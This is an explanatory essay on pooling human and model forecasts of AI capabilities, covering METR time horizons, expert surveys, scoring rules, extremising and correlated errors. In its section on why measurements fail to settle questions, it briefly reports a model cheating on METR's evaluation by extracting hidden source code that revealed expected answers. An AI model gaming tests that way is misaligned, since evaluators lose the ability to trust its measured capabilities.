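# Combining crowd and model forecasts of AI capabilities when few questions have resolved

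## Crowd forecasts, model forecasts and the shortage of outcomes

Forecasts of AI capabilities estimate what AI systems will be able to do and by when. Some come from people, through expert panels, surveys and forecasting platforms. Others come from models, the simplest of which is a line fitted to past test results and extended into the future. Combining the two is an old idea. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* (Zellner, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) reviewed more than 280 publications and found that neither source is better everywhere. Which is better depends on the amount and quality of the data, and each can make up for weaknesses in the other. But we need a record of outcomes to know how far to trust each source, and the record for AI forecasts is short.

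The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from the institute's standing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked respondents when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The corresponding year was 2028 for superforecasters, who have strong records in general forecasting, and 2037 for the public.

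Extrapolating from measured progress gives an earlier date. When the survey opened, the best model managed tasks of 1.5 hours at that success rate, as measured by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. According to *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a commentary on the measurements, this length was growing about tenfold a year, whereas METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months. Getting from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings. At tenfold a year, the trend reaches eight hours in January 2027. At the older pace, it does so in September 2027, about three years ahead of the median expert's date. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, at 3 hours 6 minutes. Starting from that measurement, the same calculation gives October 2026 at the faster pace and February 2027 at the older one.

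The experts may know of obstacles that a trend line fitted to past data can't reflect, or they may be slow to accept how fast AI is progressing. The trend line may be right about METR's tests but have little bearing on anything else. With a hundred earlier questions of this kind and their answers, we could check whether the panel or the line had come closer, but nobody has such a list.

### Scores and time horizons

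A crowd forecast combines the separate forecasts of many people into one. LEAP's crowd forecast is the median, the answer with half the panel on either side. A median can hide both disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to each source. A model-based forecast comes from an explicit procedure, and a hybrid forecast uses both human judgement and a model's output.

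A question has resolved when its answer is known and forecasts on it can be scored. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people made forecasts, including the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The institute reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Their scores are therefore (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84, both much worse than always answering 50%. If no system had reached gold-medal level, the same forecasts would have scored 0.0005 and 0.007.

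The score rewards honesty. If an event has a true probability q and a forecaster answers p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so on average nobody gains by reporting a probability they don't believe. A single question is weaker evidence, since a score of 0.95 may mean that the superforecasters badly misjudged AI or that something improbable happened. Telling which requires more resolved questions.

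LEAP's question is about an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the system completes at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, which number over a hundred and are nearly all in software. It sets each task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times, or to an estimate where it has no reliable times. The AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

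The log odds of success on a task of length t, ln(p/(1 − p)), are β(ln h − ln t), where p is the probability of success, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. An 80% chance of success corresponds to log odds of 1.39, so the 80% horizon is h·e^(−1.39/β). This is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and far shorter when the curve is flat, so a time horizon in a headline is ambiguous unless the success rate is also given.

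METR likens the human times behind its horizons to those of a new hire or freelancer who lacks a regular employee's background, and its tasks have clear criteria that a computer can check, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a system can do an employee's working day. It also does not mean that the system can work alone for eight hours. A system's chance of success varies between tasks near its 50% horizon, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

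### Three kinds of model

Fitting a trend requires the fewest assumptions. The forecaster picks a measure, fits a curve to its past values and extends the curve. For time horizons the curve is an exponential, h(t) = h₀·2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time. METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. METR also considered a curve that levels off. It found no sign of slowing in the data, and because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. A fitted exponential therefore leaves out a slowdown because one can't be estimated from the data, and the omission isn't evidence that none will come.

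Forecasters also use one trend to extend another. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes a rule of thumb for models that METR has not measured, in which the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability.

Structural simulations forecast capabilities by representing how spending, chips and research each affect the next generation of models. A current example, the AI Futures Model, forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", which *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines as an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The modellers use METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) such a system would need. An older simulation, the research group Epoch's Direct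 Approach, estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws, which describe how models improve as their training grows. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, its default settings give a median of 2036 for transformative AI, meaning AI with very large economic or social effects. Those defaults extend historical trends, and Epoch's staff did not offer the result as their overall view.

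Both simulations thus include fitted trends. A simulation and a trend line may therefore give the same date because both rely on the same measure.

Language models forecast more as a person does, by reading a question and its background and returning a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute tracks their accuracy on a benchmark called ForecastBench. A reader commenting on the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the main comparison favours the humans because it sets a single language model against the median of many superforecasters, and a median cancels some individual error. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment disputes the more excited claims for AI forecasters and recommends using them together with superforecasters, though the firm is an interested party because it has built its name on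 superforecasters. On questions about AI, a language model and a crowd may well make the same mistakes, because language models learn from text that people wrote, including people's forecasts of AI.

### Three ways of making a hybrid

LEAP also asked the same panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Tenfold annual growth from 1.5 hours, starting on the day the survey opened, gives about 7.5 hours. Doubling every seven months instead gives 3.4 hours, so the experts answered much as if the older trend still held. There are three ways to combine the 3.4-hour and 7.5-hour forecasts.

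In one, *people see the model's output before they forecast*. The organiser shows every panellist the 7.5 hours and the reasoning behind it, then asks for their forecasts. Each panellist can decide how much weight to give the figure, but if it is wrong, it may bias all their forecasts in the same direction.

In another, *a fixed formula pools separate forecasts*, and the panel answers without seeing the trend line. The geometric mean, for instance, gives √(3.4 × 7.5), or about 5 hours. Pooling the forecasts then takes no judgement, which makes the method easy to check, though someone had to choose the formula and give the panel and the trend line equal weight.

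Alternatively, *a person adjusts the model's answer*, starting from the 7.5 hours and moving it for reasons that the model leaves out. *METR Time Horizons* makes this kind of adjustment. It accepts tenfold annual growth as a description of the recent past, but expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. The argument may be right, but it is one person's, and a different analyst could move the figure up.

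*Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of this literature, concludes that human judgement remains critical where data are sparse. In AI, sparse data are therefore a reason to ask people for forecasts, but they also remove the means of checking those forecasts. The review lists three unsolved problems: how far people should trust the machine, how to handle correlated forecasts, and how people and machines can keep learning from one another.

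### Why outcomes are scarce

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, concludes that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and human researchers directed and checked it. Waiting for more forecasts to resolve will help less than one might hope.

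The most important questions won't resolve for a long time. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of hard problems in mathematics. Sarma and colleagues report that one quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%. Unless AI achieves this sooner, nobody can score these forecasts before 2040. A "by 2040" question can resolve early only as a yes, so scoring only the questions that resolve early would favor forecasters who give high probabilities to everything.

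Nearer-term questions usually rely on benchmarks. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score so close to the top that the test no longer separates them. METR's suite has a similar problem. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval around the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and left METR little with which to set an upper bound. By May, METR was calling all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR also moved to a larger suite for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tentatively estimates that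 correcting for noise in the human task times could cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published another revision in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a human about a work week. That figure is given without a success rate, so it cannot settle LEAP's question about 80% success.

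Even a good measurement may not settle a question, because people disagree about what should count. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating. The choice of tasks matters at least as much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates agents' success rate on the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks at 35% for October, up from 13% in March. Naam, a critic of the trend-line forecasts, adjusts OpenAI's data for ambiguous or impossible tasks and gets an 80% time horizon of around 16 minutes. He finds that extrapolations of METR's chart give a horizon 33 times as long, or nearly nine hours. A trend line can therefore put AI's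 time horizon past eight hours while agents at a leading laboratory fail most tasks of four to eight hours.

The problem is worse for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In one 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. LEAP's organisers wrote a tight definition, with a performance level and a cost limit, but a majority of panellists will decide whether it has been met, so forecasters are partly predicting future opinion. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected to a similar framing in an earlier question because predicting what a panel will conclude differs from predicting what will happen, and the institute revised its report.

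One model release can settle several questions at once. The market page *Best AI time horizon by August 2026* quotes an informal poll of about a dozen METR staff, which gave a 68% chance that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. A single strong model could resolve both questions as yes, in which case the second outcome would add little information to the first. As a rough guide, n outcomes with a correlation of ρ between them carry as much information about average accuracy as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten questions that correlate at 0.5 therefore carry about as much information as 1.8 independent questions.

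How much a combined forecast can achieve on so short a record depends on independence, feedback and stable base rates. Independence means that the people and the models make different mistakes, since averaging does not reduce a mistake they all share. Feedback means that forecasters, and whoever weights their forecasts, learn how earlier forecasts turned out in time to use the lesson. Stable base rates mean that the pace of comparable past cases still holds. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's researchers found AI development at Anthropic already runs very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, and that the company redacted the most important evidence for this finding. If the researchers are right, it is doubtful that base rates are stable.

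## Pooling probabilities and the need for independent judgements

Suppose a crowd gives a 10% chance that an AI system will reach some milestone by the end of the year, and a model-based forecast gives 60%. The simplest way to combine them is to take their mean, 35%. Statisticians call a mean of probabilities, weighted or not, a linear opinion pool. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, trace the idea to Francis Galton, who showed in 1907 that the plain average of a crowd's estimates was more accurate than the individual estimates. They report that more elaborate methods have improved only marginally on equal weights, and that researchers haven't agreed on which method is best.

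With two forecasts the median equals the mean, but in a larger group the median limits the influence of any one person. If five people answer 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 90%, the mean is 25% and the median is 10%. Limiting the fifth person's influence helps if she misread the question, but hurts if she is the only one who has tried the newest system.

One can also average the log odds of the forecasts. A probability of 10% has log odds of ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20, and 60% has log odds of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Their mean is −0.90, which converts back to 29%. Douven points out in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) that this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for "yes" and for "no", then rescaling the two results so that they add up to 100%.

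Pooling log odds gives much more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100% than averaging probabilities does. If the crowd had answered 0.1% rather than 10%, the mean would have fallen only to 30%, but the log odds pool would have dropped to 4%. Whether that is desirable depends on whether people who claim near-certainty are justified in doing so, and we can't judge that from a single outcome. With the crowd's forecast at 10%, the mean gets a Brier score of 0.42 and the log odds pool gets 0.50 if the milestone is reached. If it isn't, they get 0.12 and 0.08.

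### Dates and quantities

Many AI forecasts are dates or amounts rather than probabilities. An organiser can fix a probability and ask for the date ("by what year is there a 50% chance?"), or fix a date and ask for the probability. Zellner and colleagues cite an experiment in which asking for the probability worked slightly better and participants preferred it.

Answers of the first kind are quantiles. A forecaster's 25% quantile is the date by which they think the event has a 25% chance of happening. To pool by quantiles, the organiser averages everyone's 25% dates, then their 50% dates, and so on. Alternatively, the organiser can average the probabilities that people give for each date.

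Averaging quantiles and averaging probabilities can give very different forecasts. Suppose one forecaster expects a milestone around the start of 2027 and another around the start of 2031, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of one year. Averaging their quantiles gives a normal distribution centred on the start of 2029, with the same standard deviation. This forecast assigns 68% to the period between the start of 2028 and the start of 2030, although each forecaster gave it only 16%. Averaging their probabilities keeps both peaks and increases the standard deviation to 2.2 years. Neither method is correct in general. Quantile averaging makes sense if the forecasters differ through small random errors about the same process. If one expects progress to speed up and the other expects it to stall, the wider forecast with two peaks describes the situation better.

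Quantities that grow exponentially are best pooled on a log scale, for example by taking the geometric mean of two central estimates, the 3.4-hour and 7.5-hour time horizons. Dates can't always be averaged, because a forecaster who sees a 30% chance that something never happens has no date by which they think it 75% likely to have happened. The group's median date still exists as long as fewer than half of the forecasters lack such a date.

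### The case for extremising

Averages of probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two explanations in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. One is that probabilities are bounded. If the best available probability is 90%, an error can raise a forecast by at most 10 points but can lower it by up to 90, so random errors lower the mean. The median avoids this effect, and arguably so does the mean of the log odds.

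The other explanation applies to all three rules. A sensible forecaster who has seen only part of the evidence answers cautiously, saying 60% when the same evidence would justify a higher probability if it were complete. If many people answer 60% and each has seen different evidence, anyone who knew this could be much more confident than 60%.

Extremising reverses the holding back by multiplying the pooled log odds by a factor a greater than 1. This turns a probability p into pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). In the example, a factor of 1.5 moves the log odds from −0.90 to −1.34 and the forecast from 29% to 21%.

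Baron and colleagues tried this on a tournament in which 1,973 people forecast international events. They grouped forecasts by how expert people rated themselves on each question, then found the factor that gave each group the best Brier score across 80 questions. The best factor was 2.43 for the mean and 1.78 for the median among the more expert, and 3.08 and 2.34 among everyone else. This fits the theory, since people who know less should keep their forecasts closer to 50%. The non-experts' mean improved from 0.196 to 0.139, overtaking the experts' mean, which improved from 0.187 to 0.148. But the researchers chose the factors using the same questions they scored, so these improvements are overstated.

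Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, built a related method with a single parameter. It beat several widely used pooling rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by over 1,300 experts. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the concern that, in results like these, the extremizing factor gives the analyst an extra degree of freedom. Some factor other than 1 will nearly always have improved a set of past forecasts. Testing whether it will improve the next set requires outcomes that weren't used to choose it, and few AI forecasting questions have resolved.

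### What the argument assumes

Bayes' theorem makes the assumptions explicit. Suppose all the forecasters start from the same prior probability, with log odds b. Each then sees evidence that nobody else has, and the pieces of evidence are independent of one another once we know whether the event happens. Each forecaster also updates correctly, so that their forecasts are calibrated. If forecaster i ends up with log odds lᵢ, their evidence contributed lᵢ − b. Someone with all the evidence would add up the contributions and reach

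b + Σ(lᵢ − b) = Σlᵢ − (n − 1)b.

With a prior of 50%, b is zero and the pooled log odds are n times the mean log odds, so the right extremising factor is n, the number of forecasters. For the crowd's 10% and the model's 60%, the log odds add up to −1.79, which is a probability of 14%.

With a prior of 10%, the same two forecasts combine to 60%. The crowd's forecast equals the prior, so its evidence must have been neutral, and only the model's evidence moves the combined forecast from the prior. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a similar case, in which two experts with independent evidence both arrive at 25%. If they started from 50%, the combined forecast should be 10%, and if they started from 10%, it should be 50%.

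Multiplying the log odds by a factor therefore assumes a prior of 50%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that extremising should mean moving a forecast away from the base rate rather than away from 50%. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%. If the AI milestone has a base rate of 10%, extremising the log odds pool away from that rate by a factor of 1.5 raises it from 29% to 44%, whereas the usual formula lowers it to 21%. For a capability that no AI system has ever had, people can reasonably disagree about the base rate, and so about the direction in which to extremise.

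The assumption of separate evidence matters just as much. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, flips it and gets heads. A forecaster who sees this should give a 2/3 chance that the coin has two heads. If two forecasters both say 2/3 because they saw the same flip, the pooled forecast should stay at 2/3. If they saw different flips of the same coin, it should be 4/5. The two forecasts are identical in both cases, so the person pooling them has to find out how much evidence the forecasters share.

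Forecasters may also be poorly calibrated. Suppose the prior is 50% and two forecasters both say 90%, but events to which they give 90% happen only 75% of the time. Each forecaster's evidence then justifies odds of 3 to 1 rather than 9 to 1. If their evidence is separate, together it justifies odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, which is the forecast they both gave, so any extremising would overshoot. Baron and colleagues found cases in which the best extremising factor was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

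Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared evidence reduces how far the average forecast should be extremised, and can mean that it should instead be moved towards the base rate. The published version of their work, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, reports that their method moved the average towards the base rate in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. This happened much more often when the forecasts lay on both sides of the base rate.

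In 2022, the experts' forecast of AI success at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 8.6%. Extremising by 1.5 would have lowered it to 2.8% and, because a system did succeed, worsened their Brier score from 0.84 to 0.94. If no system had succeeded, the score would have improved by less than 0.01. The adjustment would have improved the score on average only if the true chance of success was below about 6%.

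### How many forecasters a crowd is worth

Forty people who share most of their evidence don't amount to forty independent forecasters, and a short derivation shows what they do amount to. Let each person's error have variance σ², and let r be the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², so the variance of the average is

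σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n.

For m independent forecasters, the variance of the average error would be σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance for n forecasters whose errors have pairwise correlation r gives the effective number of forecasters, m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r). The same formula applies to correlated outcomes. Forty people whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 40/20.5, or about two, independent forecasters.

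| Correlation of errors (r) | 10 people | 40 people | 400 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

However large the crowd, the effective number of independent forecasters can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between forecasters' errors. Fernandes (2026), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, expresses the same limit as a minimum variance of rσ², where σ² is the variance of one person's error. If r is 0.5, even an infinite crowd has a typical error 71% as large as one person's. The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions. If people consistently expect AI to progress too slowly, that bias adds to the crowd's error.

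A similar ratio appears in the theory of extremising. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar model each forecaster as using a fraction δ of all the relevant information and sharing a fraction λ of it with each of the others. The typical factor by which to extremise is then

n/(1 + (n − 1)λ) × √((1 − δ)/(1 − δ′)),

where δ′ is the fraction of the information that the group uses between them. (The factor applies on the probit scale, which behaves much like log odds.) For two forecasters who each use 30% of the information, it is 2.6 if they share nothing, 1.5 if they share half and 1 if they share everything. These are medians, and the ideal factor for any single question can be far away from them or even negative. The model also takes calibration and a prior of 50% for granted, so it explains why the right factor varies but can't supply one for a new field.

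### Why errors go together

Forecasters' errors can correlate because they share evidence. If everyone relies on the same benchmark result and it turns out to be inflated, they will all be too optimistic, though none reasoned badly. Their average is a fair summary of what was known, and only new evidence would improve it.

Social influence can also waste evidence that people have. In the best-known experiment, reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), students in Zurich answered factual questions several times, and some saw other people's answers between rounds. Their answers converged without the group becoming reliably more accurate. Farrell replied the same year that individuals had become more accurate, which matters if we consult one person instead of pooling everyone's answers. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017)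 found that the average could improve when people exchanged estimates in a network with no dominant member.

Fernandes's theory helps to reconcile these findings. Suppose three experts privately estimate 1, 5 and 3, and the one who says 5 talks to both of the others, who don't talk to each other. Each then reports the average of the estimates they have heard, including their own. The reports are 3, 3 and 4, and their mean is 3.33 instead of 3, because the central expert's estimate now has a weight of 4/9 instead of 1/3. Communication distorts the pool least when everyone has the same number of contacts and most when everyone listens to one person. In AI forecasting, a widely read forecaster or a famous chart could be that central source.

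Forecasters can also make the same error because they share a method. Two analysts with separate data will both miss a slowdown if both fit exponentials, and adding a third who does the same won't help. But people who share a source don't always share an error. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar give the example of two people who follow the same campaign speech but take different information from it, because one attends to its content and the other to the audience.

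### Correlated errors among language models

Language models learn from much of the same text, so a crowd of them may provide fewer independent judgements than its size suggests. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament for AI systems. They looked for the most accurate combination of five forecasts from four leading models and one smaller model that they had trained for forecasting. The leading models' forecasts were highly correlated, except for those of xAI's Grok 4.

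The best team of five used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Grok 4, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but the best team without it scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. These differences are small, come from 113 questions and have no confidence intervals, and the researchers chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on. They also measured how similar the forecasts were, whereas the effective number depends on how similar the errors are.

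The advantage of a different model follows from an identity that Aitchison and colleagues use. For any set of forecasts, the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. If the milestone in our example is reached, the crowd's 10% forecast has a squared error of 0.81 and the model's 60% forecast has one of 0.16, an average of 0.485. The variance is 0.0625, so the mean forecast of 35% has a squared error of 0.4225. The mean of differing forecasts always has a lower squared error than those forecasts have on average, but it can still have a higher error than the better forecast, as it does here.

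Adding a weaker model can therefore reduce error more than adding a second strong one. Suppose a strong model's errors have a variance of 1. Averaging its forecasts with those of an equally strong model reduces the variance only to 0.95 if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging them with those of a weaker model, whose errors have a variance of 1.3 and a correlation of 0.2 with the strong model's, reduces it to 0.69.

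In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in ForecastBench data. They compared 70 language-model forecasters within 16 groups and tested whether two weaker forecasters together could match the strongest in their group.

In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one weaker pair did. With about 70 pairs per group, some may have done so by luck, but the best pair came within 5% of the strongest forecaster's Brier score in every group. Adding more models didn't consistently help. The pairs relied on weights learned from earlier outcomes, and each group had more than 1,000 shared subquestions. Nobody has a comparable record for AI capabilities.

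Peng and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Jeddi and colleagues that the more accurate a language model's forecasts are, the more closely they correlate with those of human crowds. We should partly expect this, since two good forecasters will agree whenever both are right. But it also means that the most accurate language model may add the least new information to a crowd's forecast.

Tests on past questions can exaggerate what language models contribute, because the answers may have been in the models' training data. Douven put 254 questions from a prediction market to 15 models. On the original set, the large commercial models appeared 35.8% better than small ones run on a local computer. On questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, the gap was 8.9%. Models that have memorised the same answers will also agree, but their agreement is not evidence of how accurate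 they will be on open questions.

### Independence in AI forecasts

The LEAP experts forecast a 2026 time horizon close to what METR's older trend would give, so many of them may have started from METR's chart. If so, pooling their forecast with a line fitted to METR's newer measurements would combine two forecasts based on the same chart. The AI Futures Model and Naam's rule of thumb also depend on METR's time horizons. A language model that searches the web before answering will probably find the chart too, along with commentary by people who have extrapolated it.

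A fault in the measurements would affect all of these forecasts. If noise in METR's human task times inflates the best models' horizons, every forecast that starts from those horizons is too high, and adding more such forecasts will not correct the error.

Overlap can also be one-sided. Suppose the model's 60% comes from extending a published trend. The crowd has studied the same trend, knows about obstacles the trend doesn't reflect, and is calibrated. The crowd's evidence then includes all of the model's evidence, so the right pooled forecast is the crowd's 10%, and averaging would count the trend twice. But if the crowd ignored the trend or refused to believe it, the model's forecast adds information. We can't tell from the forecasts alone which is true.

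Wide disagreement between experts doesn't show that their judgements are independent. If three people give 5%, 20% and 40% to something that then happens, their forecasts are far apart but all err in the same direction. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave the Mathematical Olympiad result almost four times the chance that the superforecasters did, yet both groups' forecasts were far too low. One question can't establish a pattern, but it shows that recruiting different kinds of forecaster doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ.

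Some forecasters do have independent information. An employee who has used an unreleased model, or a manager whose company has tried and failed to automate a job, knows things that no public chart shows. But we lack a good way to measure how correlated forecasters' errors are. With ten resolved questions, an estimated r of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.25. Within one standard error, a crowd of 40 could be equivalent to anywhere from 1.3 to 3.7 independent forecasters, and the real uncertainty is greater because AI questions tend to resolve together. With so much visible overlap and so little data, leaving the pooled forecast as it is seems a safer default than extremising it.

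### Remedies and their costs

An organiser can limit social influence by collecting private forecasts before showing anyone the model's output. Asking again afterwards shows how much the output changed people's forecasts, and leaves both sets available for pooling. Asking twice takes more of the panel's time, and if the organiser pools only the first set, the result leaves out anything people learned from the model. The procedure also can't remove the influence of charts that the panel saw months earlier.

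Asking each forecaster to list the few pieces of evidence that mattered most to them would address this more directly. Heavy overlap between the lists would be a reason not to extremise. Baron and colleagues suggest asking people how much of the information available to others they have themselves, or how likely they would be to answer correctly if they had all of it. They expect noisy answers, because people would have to estimate what they don't know. Lists of sources have a similar weakness, because people often can't say what influenced them, and two people can take different information from the same page.

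Competition can also make forecasts less correlated, which can improve the pool. Zellner and colleagues describe research showing that forecasters who compete to be the most accurate tend to emphasise what only they know. But this competition rewards them for reporting something other than their true opinion, which makes their individual forecasts, and any track record built from them, harder to interpret.

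For the model side of a hybrid, the best remedy is to choose models that rely on different measurements, rather than fit several curves to the same data. One candidate is OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents succeed on its own research tasks of four to eight hours. If the log odds keep rising as they did between March 2026 (13%) and October (35%), the success rate will reach 80% around September 2027, at the late end of the range that METR's measurements gave for an eight-hour horizon. This forecast doesn't depend on METR's tasks or its human timings, but it rests on two data points from a company assessing its own products, which are too few to show whether the trend is linear.

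## Setting weights from a handful of outcomes

Once an organiser has a crowd and a model whose errors differ, they must decide how much weight to give each. Equal weights are the obvious default. Bates and Granger showed in 1969 that we could calculate better weights if we knew the size of each source's errors and the correlation between them.

### The error-minimising weight

Suppose that the crowd and the model both forecast a quantity, and that neither is too high or too low on average. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the crowd's errors, σ₂ that of the model's, and ρ the correlation between them. If the crowd gets a weight of w and the model gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

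V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the crowd's best weight:

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/D, where D = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

D is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts.

Suppose, for example, that a crowd and a model forecast a time horizon, with typical errors of 1.0 doublings for the crowd (a factor of 2) and 1.2 for the model (a factor of 2.3). If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the crowd's best weight is (1.44 − 0.36)/(2.44 − 0.72) = 0.63. That weight rises to 0.92 at a correlation of 0.8 and to 1.29 at 0.9, where the model's weight is −0.29.

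A negative weight can put the combined forecast outside the range of the two original ones. These last weights, applied on a log scale to the LEAP experts' 3.4 hours and the trend's 7.5 hours, give 2.7 hours. If the two sources nearly always err in the same direction and the model errs further, a model forecast well above the crowd's suggests that both are too high. This reasoning is sound if the correlation really is 0.9, but the model's weight changes sign at ρ = σ₁/σ₂, which is 0.83 in this example. A small error in the estimated correlation can therefore change whether the model's higher forecast raises or lowers the combined one.

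When the crowd's and the model's errors have a correlation of 0.8, equal weights give an error variance of 1.09 and the best weights give 0.997. Using the crowd alone gives 1.00, so ignoring the model achieves nearly all of the improvement over equal weights.

### Why estimated weights lose to equal ones

In practice nobody knows the error sizes or the correlation, so forecasters estimate them from past outcomes. The resulting weights often do worse than equal ones, a pattern that Stock and Watson named the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that Stock and Watson compared many weighting schemes and found that the best often adapted little or not at all to the data.

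Smith and Wallis (2009) attributed the forecast combination puzzle to sampling error in the estimated weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) sets out the clearest case, in which the true best weights are equal and estimating them can only add noise. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that even when the best weights are unequal, the estimated weights can be further from them than equal weights are.

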